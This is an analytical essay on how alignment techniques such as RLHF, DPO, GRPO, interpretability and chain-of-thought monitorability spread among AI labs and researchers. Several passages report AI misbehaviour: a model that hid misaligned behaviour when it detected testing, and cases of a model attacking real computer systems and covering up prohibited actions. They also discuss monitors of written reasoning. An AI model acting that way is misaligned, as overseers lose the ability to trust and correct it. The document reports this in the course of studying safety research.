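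Other companies built related systems. Three months before Constitutional AI, DeepMind had published Sparrow, which used human raters to judge answers against a list of rules. Google's first Gemini report, in December 2023, described a process loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, in which a model revised answers and chose between them according to Google's content policies. In 2024, OpenAI published rule-based rewards, a method in which a model checks whether an answer has particular features, such as an apology or a judgemental tone. Deliberative alignment followed at the end of that year.

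Google and OpenAI both mentioned that human judgements are expensive. OpenAI added that existing judgements can become outdated when a company changes its rules, which was also one of Anthropic's concerns. Google could learn the method from Anthropic's paper, as DeepSeek did, without hiring anyone from Anthropic. Google's use of company policy as the constitution illustrates corporate logic, because it took the technique from another lab's researchers and supplied the values itself.

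### DPO and GRPO

Stanford researchers led by Rafael Rafailov introduced DPO in 2023. They began with the objective used in RLHF, leaving out OpenAI's term for ordinary text. Mathematicians already knew the form of the model that maximises it:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best model therefore takes the original model's probabilities and raises those of answers with high rewards. Rearranging this expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

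r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The extra term is the same for both answers to a request, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) normally uses four models at once: the one in training, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model and the value model. DPO needs only the first two, and the model in training doesn't have to write new answers as it learns. But it learns from a fixed set of answers, which may become unlike its own as training continues.

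For Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta's researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used PPO in the later rounds of training. A year later they switched to DPO for Llama 3. They had tried PPO again, and reported that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. They still trained a reward model to select the best of several answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the switch did not save all the computing that a reward model requires.

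Meta could adopt DPO without recruiting the Stanford team, because the paper gave the full method and anyone could download code for it. For Llama 4, in April 2025, the company made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training again and kept a light round of DPO at the end. Meta could compare the resulting models on the same tests, so researchers' attachment to either method probably had little influence on its choice.

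Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves a different part of PPO. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and the developers score each one against the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the first answer gets an advantage of about 1.4, the middle two get 0 and the last gets −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. GRPO uses the group average in place of a value model, which can be as large as the language model itself, but the language model has to write several answers to every request. GRPO still needs a source of rewards, which can be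 a reward model or a program that checks the answer.

DeepSeek trained V3 with both GRPO, its own algorithm, and constitutional AI, a method from an American competitor. Alibaba adopted GRPO for its Qwen2.5 models in 2024, and Mistral used a modified version for Magistral in 2025. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind, so the company probably picked up GRPO from DeepSeek's papers and freely available code rather than through shared staff. In July 2025, Alibaba announced a replacement for GRPO that it said made training more stable.

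### Where professional identity is needed

The table includes a judgement on each step. "Timing" means that researchers' convictions probably explain why a company adopted a method when it did, even if it would eventually have adopted the method without them.

| Step | Main channel | Need for professional identity |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano, Irving and their team | Strong, at least for timing |
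| RLHF for chatbots at DeepMind, 2020–2022 | Irving | Moderate; competition with OpenAI also helped |
| RLHF at Anthropic, 2021–2022 | Founders, with details from papers | Moderate; the founders had the power to decide |
| RLHF at Meta, 2023 | Papers | Weak; the benefits were already public |
| Constitutional AI at Anthropic, 2022 | Founders and staff from several disciplines | Moderate, though not specific to machine learning |
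| AI feedback at Google and DeepSeek, 2023–2024 | Papers | Weak; it saved human labour |
| DPO at Meta, 2024 | Paper and code | None; Meta reported lower cost and better results |
| GRPO at Alibaba and Mistral, 2024–2025 | Papers and code | None; it removed the value model |

Professional identity mattered most before anyone had shown that a method was useful. For about five years, people who said they were worried about advanced AI did nearly all the important work on RLHF for language models. Meta and many others adopted it within about two years of the InstructGPT paper. Another explanation is that earlier language models were too weak for RLHF to be very useful, so commercially minded developers waited for stronger models. This could explain the rush after 2022, but not why others started in 2017, when their first attempt with a language model looked too unpromising to expand.

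More recent statements suggest that developers have kept the general idea of preference training but are still replacing its parts. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI was still improving its reward models in August 2026. Neither company publishes enough about its current models for outsiders to tell which algorithm it uses to learn from those rankings and rewards, or who chose that algorithm.

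## Interpretability and readable reasoning: methods with less commercial return

A company could adopt preference training for profit alone, but interpretability and readable reasoning add much less to a product. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet gets the same answer whether or not anyone understands the model's internal computations, and may prefer a model that skips the written reasoning and answers sooner. If developers chose techniques based on cost and performance, they would likely spend little on interpretability and drop readable reasoning as soon as it made a model perform worse. When a company keeps paying for either, researchers' norms become a more plausible explanation.

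These methods do have some commercial return, though. Interpretability can help engineers find out why a product misbehaves. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks in 2026 with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about an acquisition or partnership. Readable reasoning has also taken little extra effort so far, because models that learn from human text tend to reason in ordinary language without further training. Developers would give up much by keeping it only if they found a better way for models to think.

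### Chris Olah's three employers

Chris Olah is the clearest candidate in interpretability for a researcher who carried an earlier approach into alignment work. At Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, he worked on ways to visualise what parts of an image-recognition network respond to. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and led a team that traced how those parts connect into "circuits", such as one that combines detectors for windows and wheels to recognise a car. At the end of 2020 he left to help found Anthropic, where his team applied the same approach to language models.

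Olah has no university degree, so doctoral training can't explain his persistence. He also helped build the occupation whose standards he followed. In 2017 he co-founded *Distill*, an online journal where interpretability researchers could publish long, interactive explanations that would not fit in a conference paper.

His moves alone don't show how much of the influence was his and how much was his employers', because he chose all three and founded one of them. What Google and OpenAI did after he left is better evidence. The research should have stopped at both companies if it had depended on him alone, and continued much as before if it had been settled company practice.

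OpenAI and Google both continued interpretability research after Chris Olah left. OpenAI's next prominent project came in 2023, when its researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in an older model. In 2024 it trained a very large sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, using a method that Olah's team at Anthropic had helped to make popular the year before, so OpenAI took some of its direction from people who had left. Google kept other interpretability researchers, and it regained Olah's kind of research partly by hiring Neel Nanda, who had worked with him at Anthropic and now leads Google DeepMind's best-known interpretability team.

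Nick Cammarata studied circuits with Olah at OpenAI and still studies neurons and circuits, now at Goodfire. The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. OpenAI would have had less reason to look outside for interpretability expertise if that expertise belonged to the company, as the corporate logic assumes.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

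Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives as the best-known example a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts.

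Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the aim as finding sparse, linear reconstructions of a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Call the list of activations at one layer x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x:

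x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern of activations that the autoencoder has learned, each z gives the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. A typical training objective is to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the number or size of the non-zero z's)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few patterns at a time. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a pattern and try to identify what those passages have in common. One pattern might respond to question marks, another to medical advice.

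The loss doesn't measure whether the patterns are the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to get better reconstructions from fewer patterns. The team then tried them on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests from users. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how sparse autoencoders compared on this task with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

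The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked dangerous. They expected the sparse autoencoder to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

They found the opposite. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier using one of the autoencoder's patterns couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 patterns could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that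 the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in its data. One pattern separated harmful requests from harmless ones because it responded to questions, which appeared only in the harmless set. Correcting such faults improved the data for both methods. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple alternatives could also reveal such coincidences.

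Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but kept the method as one tool among several. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change, from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on tasks. Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

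In a public exchange with the DeepMind researchers, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to the test, arguing that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, so a failure should lower expectations of interpretability more generally. The DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, the method's known flaws and the shortage of convincing successes. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model probably had "a big update to make".

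### Standards, priorities and evidence

The method's poor test results are the simplest explanation for DeepMind's decision, but such results change a team's plans only if its members agree that a complicated method must beat a simple one, and that they should report it when it doesn't. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that disappeared each time the researchers looked hard for a better comparison. They "really wanted SAEs to win", but came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution. Treating negative results this way is a professional standard, and Google had no obvious commercial reason to let its researchers publish disappointing results.

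Evidence alone also does not explain why the companies differed. Anthropic's researchers could read the same results, yet its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Anthropic had helped to develop the method and already had people and software devoted to it. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since both companies found sparse autoencoders useful for exploring what a model has learned.

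Professional standing may help to explain why the method became so popular. One critic in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the field's long attachment to mechanistic interpretability. This would fit the prediction that respected researchers have more say over methods, but it is weak evidence because the critic is a long-standing sceptic. Researchers also had technical reasons to try sparse autoencoders, and they had been openly discussing the technique's weaknesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out many of those weaknesses two months before DeepMind reported its results. Its 29 authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, small research organisations and universities.

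Deferring to a leading researcher and respecting fair comparisons are both professional norms, and they seem to have conflicted here. The professional account can therefore explain both the rise and the fall of the method after the fact. It would be more useful if it predicted when researchers will defer and when they will insist on a test. They may defer while nobody has a good test, just as the mutual fund managers kept following local tradition when they disagreed about what counted as success.

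DeepMind's researchers appear more attached to their skills than to any technique. They wrote that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer to other safety problems, and that they didn't much care whether their team kept its name. They advised colleagues to start with the simplest methods, such as changing a prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. If a researcher carried this identity to a new employer, she would bring a way of investigating models, and we should not expect her to defend sparse autoencoders.

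### Anthropic's turn to near-term safety work

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looked more promising. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

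Company priorities are easier to see in this decision than in DeepMind's. Lindsey says one reason for the change is the growing number of investigations into Claude's behaviour, including some into cases where the model attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Anthropic needs to find out what happened in such cases and explain it to the public. A manager would want the interpretability team to help even if its members would rather spend the year on basic science.

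Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic influenced each other. DeepMind's main example of useful interpretability was a project by Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations in later tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. DeepMind's researchers took this as evidence that a crude method and a partial understanding could be enough, and they recommended that approach to the whole field, including Anthropic.

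Some people in the field think the change is a mistake. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement argued that asking for research to be useful within ten years discourages important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. They disagree about what good research is, so even a researcher loyal to the profession's standards could favour either programme. Cammarata remains committed to the older one. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition, and that ordinary changes to the design of an image model make at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, much of the work on sparse autoencoders was trying to separate concepts that were not badly mixed together.

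### A norm for written reasoning

In July 2025, 41 people from companies, research groups, universities and a government institute published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper about keeping models' reasoning readable. It begins with how current language models work. A model computes each word, or part of a word, by passing information upward through a fixed number of layers. It cannot directly send a result from the top layers back to the bottom, so it has to write the result down and read it again. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the written text, which people can usually follow because the model learned from human writing.

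If developers reward a model's written reasoning for being short, polite or inoffensive, it may become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding only correct final answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. A new architecture might also let models do more of their thinking in numbers that nobody can read.

The paper contains three recommendations for developers:

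1. Develop good tests of how much a model's written reasoning reveals.
2. Publish the results in system cards.
3. Consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to give readability some weight and to explain themselves if they give it up. This is weaker than a rule against training on written reasoning. They accept that a developer might trade a small loss of readability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they warn that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its present form could rule out better safety methods.

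| Employer in July 2025 | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, Amazon and Magic | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Other companies, nonprofits and universities | 10 |

The paper looks like the work of an occupational community. Researchers at six competing developers agreed on a standard, and they state in a note that the views are their own, not necessarily their employers'. Geoffrey Irving, who had brought RLHF from OpenAI to DeepMind, signed it while at the UK AI Security Institute. The four experts who endorsed it included John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, at Safe Superintelligence.

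It is harder to say how far the authors acted independently of their companies. They included Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who led research at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. People with that authority can turn their professional opinions into company practice, so their support doesn't show whether researchers with less power could do the same. The community was also limited, with no authors from xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

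Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the paper, did not work for a developer when it appeared. All three later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI may have hired them because they held this norm, but it could equally have wanted their technical skills.

### What developers did next

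Researchers took up the first recommendation within three months, when *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two inexpensive measures, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning includes what the reader would need to reach the same answer. Any capable language model can score both using the paper's prompt.

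The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association funded by AI companies, then adopted much of the argument. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommended standard measurements and called on developers to use them in decisions about development and release. It also warned that "technical and commercial pressures" could end the opportunity to monitor chains of thought. This is an unusual admission for such a body, and it supports the assumption that market logic works against readable reasoning.

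On the second recommendation, Korbak said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject. Developers have also published findings that a company concerned only with its image would have had reason to leave out. Lindsey cites reports by Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2 and by OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra that suggest written reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve.

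Such a decline does not mean that a developer broke the norm, because a more capable model may need to write down less even if nobody rewarded it for what it wrote. A system card can also contain a full set of measurements without showing how the developer trained the model. Outsiders can therefore check the second recommendation much more easily than whether a company avoided training that damages readability.

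Safety policies have moved more slowly. Google DeepMind's policy contains no instruction to preserve readable reasoning. OpenAI's test of how easily it can monitor a model is close to the paper's third recommendation and came 16 months after it. This timing fits the idea that researchers wrote their norm into policy. But OpenAI had also just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave its executives a strong reason of their own to want models they could monitor.

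None of these steps has yet required a developer to give up much. Measuring readability takes some computing and a few paragraphs in a system card. A harder test would come if a company found an architecture that made its models clearly better but their reasoning unreadable. If the company rejected it while competitors adopted it, that would be strong evidence that the norm mattered. Based on market incentives, we would expect the company to use it, perhaps with a careful explanation in the system card. The paper's recommendations would permit this.

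Some researchers now want to train models to keep their reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a suitable training objective made reasoning more useful to monitors, whether or not the model's reasoning had already deteriorated. How long the gains would survive further training is uncertain. The proposal departs from the practice of not training on written reasoning but serves the same purpose. If developers adopt it, a historian would record a breach if the norm is defined as "do not train on reasoning", but an improvement in method if it is defined as "keep reasoning informative".

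### Behaviour or internals

Readable reasoning and interpretability are different ways to study a model. Lindsey calls reading a model's outputs and written reasoning "black-box" methods, and inspecting its activations "white-box" methods. The two groups of specialists overlap less than one might expect. Only Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom co-wrote both the 2025 paper on readable reasoning and the one on open problems in interpretability.

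Researchers disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise attempts to find something like a belief or an intention by matching it to a pattern inside a model. They consider such methods too fragile and want researchers to begin with demanding tests of behaviour across many realistic situations, using internal evidence as support. DeepMind's advice to try prompts and written reasoning first partly matches this approach. An interpretability researcher could reply that a model may behave well in every test for the wrong reasons, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do.

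A safety team's specialism matters for what a company adopts, because specialists tend to recommend the tools they know. Anthropic's interpretability team concluded that less informative written reasoning makes white-box monitoring more urgent, a reasonable inference that also favours the team's own expertise. *Monitorability Is Trainable* responds to the same problem by proposing to repair the written reasoning. Knowing which of these specialisms a developer's safety team came from might help an outsider predict which course the developer will take, but knowing only that it employs machine-learning researchers would not.

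## Career records: what changes when researchers move

The specialism of a developer's safety team can help an outsider predict its methods only if researchers keep their specialisms when they change jobs. Chris Olah kept his through three employers, but he is famous and helped found the last of them. Economists who followed tens of thousands of less famous researchers from job to job found that publishing, one of the strongest habits of academic life, depends heavily on the employer.

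### From university to industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched people who had published scientific papers with US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. They counted people as AI researchers if they published more in AI or a neighbouring field, such as computer vision, than in any other. This gave them 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry here means any employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as Google.

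People who change jobs may differ from people who stay, for instance by being more ambitious or less happy. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared researchers who left academia between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one academic job to another in the same period. They counted a departure only if the person had spent the previous four years in academia and then spent the next four outside it.

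| | Two years before leaving | Three years after leaving, relative to academic movers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.1 | 65% lower |
| Chance of publishing in a given year | 65% | 30 points lower |
| Patents a year | 0.06 | 530% higher |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 4% | 6 points higher |
| Earnings | – | 63% higher |

Patents rose from a very low base. At these rates, a researcher would go from one patent about every 17 years to one every two or three. The earnings gain is unusually large even for people leaving universities, since scientists across all fields who made a similar move gained only 23%.

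The fall in publishing counts against the simplest version of the professional account. If researchers published because their occupation expected it, and kept that norm when they moved, changing employers should have made much less difference. Sauermann and Stephan also found that company scientists published less, but they observed each scientist only once. Akcigit and colleagues followed the same people before and after the move, so lasting differences between individuals cannot explain the drop. In the mover design, this is a large employer effect on publishing.

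Self-selection could still explain some of the difference. Researchers who are tired of writing papers have more reason to leave a university than those who enjoy it, and the comparison controls only for what all job changers have in common. Two years before the move, researchers who left academia were publishing 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 for those who later took another academic job. But the two groups' output had been moving in parallel, which makes a sudden loss of interest less likely.

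Employers also have more power over publishing than over most other habits. A company can forbid a paper or leave a researcher no time to write it, and she may continue the same kind of research without outsiders knowing. Publication output fell gradually, by about 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later and 59% the year after that. The decline was probably gradual partly because papers that researchers finished at university keep appearing after they leave.

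Many of the employers in the Census records have little interest in research. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) looked instead at moves to six large technology firms: Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Their data cover 150,000 people worldwide who published at computer science conferences. Five years after moving, those who had joined one of the six firms were publishing about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Some of that gap may be a return to normal, because the output of those who joined the firms had been rising unusually fast before they moved.

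The firms seem to have influenced what people published as well as how much. Papers at AI conferences fell by 46%, and papers in other areas of computer science by 65%. People who joined the six firms also became more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, and less likely to write such a paper in other areas. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Both findings could be right if large firms produce a few very influential papers and many with little influence. Neither study identifies the methods people used.

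### Papers as a credential

Firms that publish little can still care a lot about papers when they hire. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this using the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, which publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers. Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10. Papers that average above 6.5 usually get in and papers below 5 usually don't, but between those scores acceptance is partly luck. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another of the three, papers were sent to a second editor, who rejected about 60% of those the first had accepted.

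The researchers began with about 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar referees' scores, education and earlier jobs. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms over the next three years by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the method and the year. In their preferred analysis, the effect on students and postdocs was 9.4 points. Even after weighting, accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average, so better work may account for part of the effect.

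A conference paper works as a credential that other researchers award and firms pay for. Companies spend between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR in return for a booth and a chance to recruit. In July 2026, The Information reported that young people with AI doctorates were constantly queuing at OpenAI's booth at another leading conference, in Seoul.

Universities also value acceptance at ICLR. Among students and postdocs, it mainly moved men towards the six firms and women towards tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues think universities' efforts to hire more women may be one reason. But firms seem to value AI papers more than universities do. Among people finishing a doctorate, each AI paper raised the chance of a first job at one of the six firms by 0.7 percentage points, whereas papers in other areas of computer science predicted an academic job.

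Peer reviewers have some influence over whom large firms hire, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect of a profession, but almost none over what those people do afterwards. A conference can retract a fraudulent paper, but the author may go on working, unlike a doctor who loses her licence.

### Other ways in

Of the 150,000 people in Miserocchi and colleagues' data, 56% reported having a doctorate. The share of new PhDs working at one of the six firms three years after graduating rose from 5% for the 2005 cohort to 11% for the 2020 cohort, while the share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26% to 15%. People who want to work on alignment can now also apply for a fellowship.

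The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That 75% includes people at nonprofits and in government as well as at developers. In summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications for about 120 places. Language models did the early screening and scoring, and mentors ranked the applicants who passed.

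Alumni of the MATS fellowship value its effect on their reputations almost as much as what they learned. Among 123 who answered a MATS survey in 2025, 32 named better research or technical skills as a benefit, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. People who did well are more likely to answer such a survey, so it is better evidence of what kind of help successful alumni think they got than of how much the programme helps the average fellow.

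MATS also teaches particular methods. It credits its fellows with helping to develop sparse autoencoders for interpretability, among other lines of research. Each group of about 120 fellows has around 100 mentors, so MATS could spread several approaches across many employers, though perhaps not a single shared one. Some mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow may learn a company's way of working before ever working at one.

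Company fellowships make the professional and corporate explanations even harder to separate. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each. It doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects and fellows choose among them. Over 65% of fellows have published their work, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25% and 50% of earlier fellows received an offer.

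Anthropic's fellowship resembles the Bolivian bank that hired inexperienced graduates and trained them itself. If a physicist learns alignment research at Anthropic and stays there, her use of Anthropic's methods is better evidence of the company's influence than of the profession's. The many fellows who go elsewhere are more interesting, because they could take those methods to other organisations. OpenAI began a similar programme in September 2026 and said it would rank research ability above specific credentials, though applicants must supply references (OpenAI, 2026). Its first fellows finish in February 2027, so there are no placement figures yet.

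None of these routes leads to a licence or a legally binding code of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics, but researchers don't have to be members to train a model. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an alignment field that mostly vets people through personal acquaintance. To join the Alignment Forum, a leading site for alignment research, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. An independent researcher who had recently recruited a team told Transformer that it was much easier to take on people he already knew.

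Outsiders without such contacts have little information about who is a machine-learning researcher. *How much technical talent is there?* used 585 résumés, which reviewers rated by hand, to build a method for recognising these researchers. A version of the method found nine among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, a result the paper called implausibly low.

Reputation is the field's main substitute for a licence, but it probably has less effect on a researcher whom several rich companies want to hire at once. If one former colleague disapproves of how she trained a model, she can ask plenty of other people for a reference.

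### Company rules on publishing

An employer that hires researchers for their papers can still restrict what they publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of research papers. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the changes included a six-month wait for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

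A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said people became reluctant to start a project if they expected the review to block the paper. A company can therefore influence which methods its researchers work on without giving orders about them.

Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there, had earlier found the company's review of papers too strict, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of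 Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

These rules can apply even to researchers who never leave a university. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals* requires outside researchers who receive its funding to coordinate publication through an agreed company review. An economics professor could therefore need to go through OpenAI before releasing a paper.

DeepMind's 2025 rules came too late to cause the fall in publishing that Akcigit and colleagues measured. Everyone in their comparison had moved by 2018. At that time, according to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI were still fairly welcoming to basic research. A researcher who joins either company today might well publish even less than those in the Census data who moved.

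### Movement between companies

The economists' data also end before the current competition for researchers. The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that shared them exclusively with Fortune. Zeki sells such data, so it benefits from attention to its findings. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026.

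| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 25% |

DeepMind was still gaining more people than it lost, but the ratio was down from about 12 arrivals for each departure in the second quarter of 2023. In the latest year, 60% of those who left went to three competitors. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading developers as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Lilian Weng, for example, left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines and has since returned to OpenAI.

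The fastest-growing companies consist largely of newcomers. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and by 97% a year at OpenAI. If the past year matched those averages, at least 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and about half of OpenAI's, joined during that year. That many new people could change a company's methods, or they could adopt the existing ones, since a team that trains one large model together has to agree on software, data and a procedure.

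Zeki left out managers and executives, who may include the few people who decide how to train a released model. Public profiles also tend to show where people work much more reliably than what they do there. Zeki records broad areas of expertise but not specific methods. For example, specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined.

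Why people left DeepMind is less clear than where they went. Zeki suggested that tighter publication rules had made the company less attractive to researchers. If people gave up good jobs to publish freely, that would be strong evidence of a professional norm. But the current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". Those who moved to OpenAI would also have found a review process for papers there.

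### Three readings of mobility

Researchers who move often may drop their old norms at each new job, spread those norms to new employers, or choose employers who already share them. Each possibility implies a different sequence of events.

| Reading | The researcher's methods after the move | The new employer's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Movers shed norms | Change to match those of her new colleagues | Stay as they were |
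| Movers spread norms | Stay as they were | Change to resemble hers after she arrives |
| Movers choose like-minded employers | Stay as they were | Resembled hers before she arrived |

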